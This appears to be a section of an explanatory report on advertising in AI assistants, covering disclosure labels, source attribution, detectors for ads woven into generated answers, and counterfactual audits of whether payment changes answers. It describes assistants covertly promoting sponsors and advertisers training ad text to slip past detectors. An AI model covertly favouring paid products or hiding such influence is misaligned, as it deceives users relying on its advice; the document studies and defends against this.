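The application also has to connect each label to the right part of the answer. If every item has an identifier and the model includes it when recommending a hotel, the application can place the label beside the hotel's name. If the model leaves the identifier out, the application can still list the paid items below the answer. Readers would then know that the model had received paid material, but not whether that material had changed the recommendation.

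Server owners have a good reason to omit the annotation, since agents tend to avoid items labelled "Sponsored". Persuading a few large advertising networks to adopt the standard would not be enough, because many owners insert their own adverts. A directory could refuse to list servers that fail its checks, but owners could still reach users in other ways.

An application could remove the penalty for honest flagging by showing the flag to the user and hiding it from the model. But then the model couldn't take the payment into account when giving advice. The application could instead remove flagged items from the model's input and display them in a separate slot, which would restore the answer-first order. This would protect users better, but it would give owners an even stronger reason not to flag anything.

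### Showing where unpaid claims come from

Most outside material in an answer is unpaid, but the reader still needs to know who is making a claim. Suppose a hotel writes on its website that it is "five minutes from the beach". The assistant can quote those words, paraphrase them with attribution ("according to the hotel, the beach is five minutes away"), or state that the beach is five minutes away and add a link. If it only adds a link, the assistant makes the claim in its own trusted voice, and the reader may have to click to learn that it came from the hotel.

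People rarely click the sources cited in AI search summaries. For *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked a source inside the summary in 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. Some may have read a source's name without clicking, and Google may show summaries mostly for questions that need no further reading. Still, an assistant can't count on people opening a source to find out who wrote it.

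People who do open a cited source may find that it doesn't support the claim. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025) found that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made when using web search lacked support in the sources it cited. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news and found serious sourcing problems in 31%, including missing and misleading attributions. Developers have since replaced these models, and neither test covered shopping, so current assistants may do better at recommending hotels.

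Quotations are the easiest to check. The application can copy the words from the stored page and display them in a box, so the model can't alter them. Checking a paraphrase requires a person or another model to judge whether the meaning is the same. An exact quotation can still mislead if it leaves out the next sentence, which might explain that a hotel described as "five minutes away" is five minutes away by car.

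A citation can be accurate and still point to a biased source, such as a company's ranking of its own products. The application could compare the source's web address with the seller's and add a note such as "from the hotel's own website". This check would miss a review site that the seller secretly owns, but it is simple and would cover many ordinary cases.

Source links also need to look different from adverts. Some participants in Tang and colleagues' study mistook advertising links for references, and readers could easily make the same mistake if both appeared as similar cards with logos. If the platform earns commission from a source link, the link is a paid placement and needs a disclosure label. Snyder points out that such arrangements are harder to notice than ordinary adverts.

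### What separation costs

Woven adverts would probably sell more than separate ones. In the bookshop experiment, 61.2% of readers chose a sponsored book when the assistant promoted it, and 26.8% did when it came first in the list with a neutral description. If advertising income rose in line with sales, promotion in the text would earn about 2.3 times as much:

$$\frac{61.2}{26.8} \approx 2.3$$

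This is only a rough guide, since a neutral listing in the answer is not the same as a separate slot. But at that ratio, a company could lose more than half its users before adverts woven into answers earned it less than separate ones, so fear of losing users may be a weak safeguard.

OpenAI needs money. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) cites internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion for the company by the end of 2026, far more than its adverts bring in.

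Weaving adverts into answers has its own drawbacks. *LERA* notes that systems that choose adverts from generated text often have to run the model several times, and that an inserted advert can change the tone, detail and length of the whole answer. Readers may also get less of what they asked for. A prompt in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) calls for exactly three sentences that answer the question and advertise a company, and "not something like appending the ads after just answering the question". If one of those sentences is about the company, only two are left to answer the question. Xu and colleagues add that their system inserts finished adverts, which avoids the risk of a model inventing claims about the product.

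An assistant without adverts avoids all these problems, but someone still has to pay for it. On ChatGPT's free plan, people who turn off adverts get tighter limits and can lose deep research, a tool for longer investigations.

The answer-first design would also make some ordinary requests less convenient. A traveller who wanted to add a hotel from an advert to their itinerary would have to type its name into the main conversation, because the assistant would have no record of the advert.

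## Detecting hidden promotion and testing answer independence

If a company secretly sold mentions in its assistant's answers, outsiders would have only the text to examine. They could search a single answer for promotional sentences, or compare many answers to learn whether payment had changed them. These tasks need different tools, because a promotional sentence may be unpaid, and payment can change answers without adding anything that sounds like an advert.

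### Training a detector

Ordinary ad blockers recognise an advert by its web address or the code that loads it. An advert written into an assistant's answer has neither, so a detector has to rely on the wording. In *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024) sent 4,868 commercial search queries to Microsoft Copilot and YouChat, then had GPT-4 insert adverts into copies of the answers, changing one sentence in each. They trained two small language models on pairs of neighbouring sentences, some with an advert and some without.

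*Precision* is the share of flagged answers that contain an advert, and *recall* is the share of adverts that the detector flags. The better model reached 98% precision and 97% recall on products that were not in its training data. GPT-4, with no training for the task, reached 48% precision and 77% recall. Unfamiliar subjects were harder for the better model, whose precision on holiday answers was 84% when the researchers left holidays out of the training data.

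Some of this success came from phrases GPT-4 repeated. It introduced 399 of the adverts with "for those who", and a detector that learns such a phrase may fail when another model writes the advert.

### New models and subtler wording

That weakness showed up in a research competition the following year, described in *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025). The organisers collected new answers, took products from real search adverts and had several models write the promotions. The teams trained their detectors mainly on the 2024 data. The winning detector had 79% precision and 76% recall. The smaller of Schmidt and colleagues' two models fell from 99% precision and 91% recall on the old data to 73% and 48% on the new data.

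The organisers also trained a detector on adverts like the ones in the test, and it reached 95% precision and 98% recall. The teams' detectors therefore had trouble with the new adverts mainly because they had not been trained on similar ones, not because the adverts were especially hard to detect.

Advertisers can also train against a detector. One team's model learned to write adverts that were hard to spot, and 28% of them got past the organisers' detector. Another team kept the versions of its adverts that its own detector was least likely to flag. That detector then caught 23% of the team's own adverts and 66% of other teams' adverts.

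*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* tested this kind of evasion more systematically. Newer models, including GPT-5 mini, rewrote the adverts for the same products in the same answers. In the hardest version, they had to hide the promotion, give practical reasons for choosing the product, and avoid giveaway openings such as "consider". The table compares five of the seven detectors on the original adverts and these subtler ones.

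| Detector | Precision, original | Recall, original | Precision, subtle | Recall, subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (word lists) | 88.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 43.0% |
| MiniLM (sentence pairs) | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96.5% | 62.7% |
| ModernBERT (sentence pairs) | 96.4% | 97.7% | 95.7% | 80.8% |
| BERT (each word in context) | 98.7% | 98.3% | 98.6% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT (each word in context) | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.9% |

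The random forest is light enough to run on almost any phone, but it missed more than half of the subtle adverts. The best detector did almost as well on these as on other adverts, but it was worse at marking exactly which words belonged to the advert, with precision and recall of about 69% on the subtle ones. An ad blocker needs those boundaries to delete the advert and keep the rest of the answer. Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* asked entrants to locate the advert and then rewrite the answer without it.

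Real adverts could be harder to find than any of these. The researchers knew of no public collection of real adverts woven into answers, so they used artificial ones added to finished answers. They did not test a system like Dütting and colleagues' word-by-word auction, where there may be no separate advert to find.

### Why a flagged sentence is weak evidence of payment

About 30% of the answers in these tests contained an advert. Suppose only 1% of a real assistant's answers did, or 1,000 out of 100,000. If the detectors kept their test error rates, the 2025 winner would find 758 of the answers with an advert and wrongly flag about 8,800 without one, so only 8% of the answers it flagged would contain an advert. The best detector in the table would find 998 and wrongly flag about 220, so 82% of the answers it flagged would contain one.

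Many apparent false alarms do flag promotional text, though. Schmidt and colleagues had three people review 50 answers that GPT-4 had flagged although nobody had inserted an advert, and a majority of them judged 26 of the answers to be advertising. The search assistants had sometimes copied the tone of company websites they had retrieved. Someone who wants less promotion would want these sentences flagged, but they aren't evidence that anybody paid the platform. A detector also can't catch an answer that leaves out a cheaper rival, because the omission leaves no text to flag.

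### Designing a counterfactual audit

Only a comparison with an uninfluenced baseline can reveal a change in framing, as Qiu and Mei argue. For ChatGPT, a counterfactual audit could work like this:

1. Write several hundred questions that people ask before buying something. Include some on subjects where ChatGPT shows no adverts, as a check on the method.
2. Create similar accounts and assign them at random to have adverts or not.
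3. Put each question to both groups at nearly the same time, in new conversations, and repeat this over several days.
4. Have people or software record the results without knowing which group an answer came from.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Brands named | Share of answers that mention Hotel A |
| Order | Share that put Hotel A first |
| Framing | Share that suggest buying a treadmill instead of going for a walk |
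| Omissions | Share that leave out the cheapest suitable hotel |

Auditors can count omissions only if they decide beforehand what a good answer should include. They should also check any automated scoring by hand, since errors in Maier and colleagues' software at first made models look much less biased than they were.

A detector that is too unreliable for single answers can still help here, because its errors affect both groups. Suppose the true share of answers with a promotional sentence rises from 20% to 25%. With the 2025 winner's misses and false alarms, the measured share would rise from about 22.3% to 25.6%. This difference is smaller than the true one but still measurable with enough answers.

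### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose ChatGPT names a hotel in 20% of answers without adverts and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 25%. The usual standard allows a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and requires an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of independent answers needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.75)}{(0.25 - 0.20)^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

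The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The bracket on the right measures how much yes-or-no results vary by luck. An auditor would need about 2,180 answers in all. Detecting a rise from 20% to 35% would take about 135 answers per group, but detecting a rise to 21% would take about 25,600. With the imperfect detector above, detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 2,560 per group.

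Answers from the same account may not be independent, because they can share a history. If each account supplies $m$ answers and their correlation is $\rho$, the auditor has to multiply the sample size by $1 + (m - 1)\rho$. With 20 answers per account and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the auditor needs about 2,130 answers from 107 accounts in each group.

An auditor who tests 100 brands at the 5% level should expect about five to look significant even if adverts change nothing, so they need to choose the main measure in advance or correct for the number of tests.

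Finding no difference doesn't prove independence. If the hotel appeared in 20% of 1,090 answers in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.4 percentage points either way. That would rule out a large effect, but a one-point shift across a service with more than a billion weekly users could be worth a lot to an advertiser.

### What else could explain a difference

Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, point out that AI outputs are personalised, keep changing and lack clear provenance. Random variation is the easiest of these problems to handle, since collecting more answers reduces its effect. Personal history is harder because new accounts with memory turned off, though easy to compare, would miss any influence that depends on what ChatGPT knows about a user.

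Model updates can make a comparison of answers from before and after adverts arrived unreliable. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* reports that brands' visibility in ChatGPT began to shift on 1 December 2025, and calls this a "smoking gun". But adverts did not start until February, and companies change their models for many reasons. The marketing agency's data can't distinguish preparation for advertising from an ordinary update. Asking both groups at the same time avoids most of this problem.

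Comparing ChatGPT's free plan with the ad-free Plus plan has a similar flaw. Plus may use a different model or search more thoroughly, and either difference could change which hotels it names.

### Finding a fairer comparison

OpenAI's current help page still lists an option to turn off adverts on the free plan. This gives a much better comparison than Plus, because an auditor can randomly choose which free accounts get the setting. The comparison isn't perfect, since accounts with adverts off have a lower message limit, and the software might handle an account differently as it nears that limit. The auditor should therefore ask only a few questions a day and avoid any that need a tool missing from one group. OpenAI has changed its advertising terms several times this year, so the auditor should also check on the day of the test what the setting does.

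As a second check, an auditor could compare Temporary Chats, which have no adverts on any plan, with ordinary new chats on the same free accounts. Turning off memory and chat history would keep both kinds of chat from drawing on past conversations.

Neither comparison can detect an influence that affects both groups in the same way, such as a change in the model's training or a payment that raises a hotel's page in the search index for everyone.

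An auditor could test whether a particular payment affects answers by buying adverts. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes researchers who posed as a Facebook advertiser and ran adverts for real jobs to measure discrimination in who received the adverts. An auditor working with a small hotel could advertise it in ChatGPT during randomly chosen weeks and ask the same questions every week. If ChatGPT named the hotel more often in the advertising weeks, that would be good evidence that payment affected answers. The test would need many weeks, and it would not detect a platform that favoured only its largest advertisers.

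OpenAI (2026) promises answer independence, but no outside test of it seems to have been published. The nearest work is an audit by Lurie and colleagues. *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* (Communicate Online) reports that the audit used 91 simulated accounts to collect 3,602 adverts, so it studied the adverts themselves, not their effect on the answers.

Such audits usually depend on invented accounts, and researchers often hide this from the platform so that it treats the accounts as ordinary users, which can expose the researchers to legal risk under anti-fraud laws. Running the accounts by hand is also slow. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes having AI agents run them. This would make it easier to collect thousands of answers, but according to the paper, audits without inside access also suffer from unrepresentative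 samples and limited observation, and more accounts alone would not solve either problem.

### What inside access would add

An outside audit can show that answers changed, but often not why. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights makes the related point that users can't check for subtle favouritism without access to OpenAI's training data or fine-tuning process. Different records would answer different questions:

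| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Logs of the model's full input | Whether an advert, a bid or a paid listing reached the model |
| Dated system prompts | Whether the operator told the model to favour a sponsor |
| Training records | Whether clicks or sales helped to train the model or choose between versions |
| Advert archive | Which companies advertised, when and on what subjects |

An advert archive is the easiest of these to publish because it doesn't need to contain any conversations. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to keep one. Auditors could use an assistant's archive to find out which brands to test and when their campaigns began. It would not reveal a secret payment for a mention in an answer, because the payment would appear only if the company listed it as an advert.

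A company could give approved researchers more access without exposing private chats by letting them send their own questions to a fixed version of the model and see its full input. They could remove a paid listing or a line of the system prompt, run the model again thousands of times, and measure the effect of that one change. Personal history and model updates would not affect the results. The researchers would still have to trust that the test system matched the one the public uses.

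An inspector with legal powers could check that by comparing the test system with logs from unannounced dates. Because logs contain people's conversations, the inspector would have to follow strict privacy rules and might look only at conversations from the auditors' own accounts.

Training is the hardest part to inspect, because there may be no version of the model developed without commercial pressure to compare against. If a model released after adverts began suggests more purchases than an earlier one, the cause could be one of the many other differences between them. Records of what the company rewarded in training, and of why its managers chose one version over another, would be more informative.
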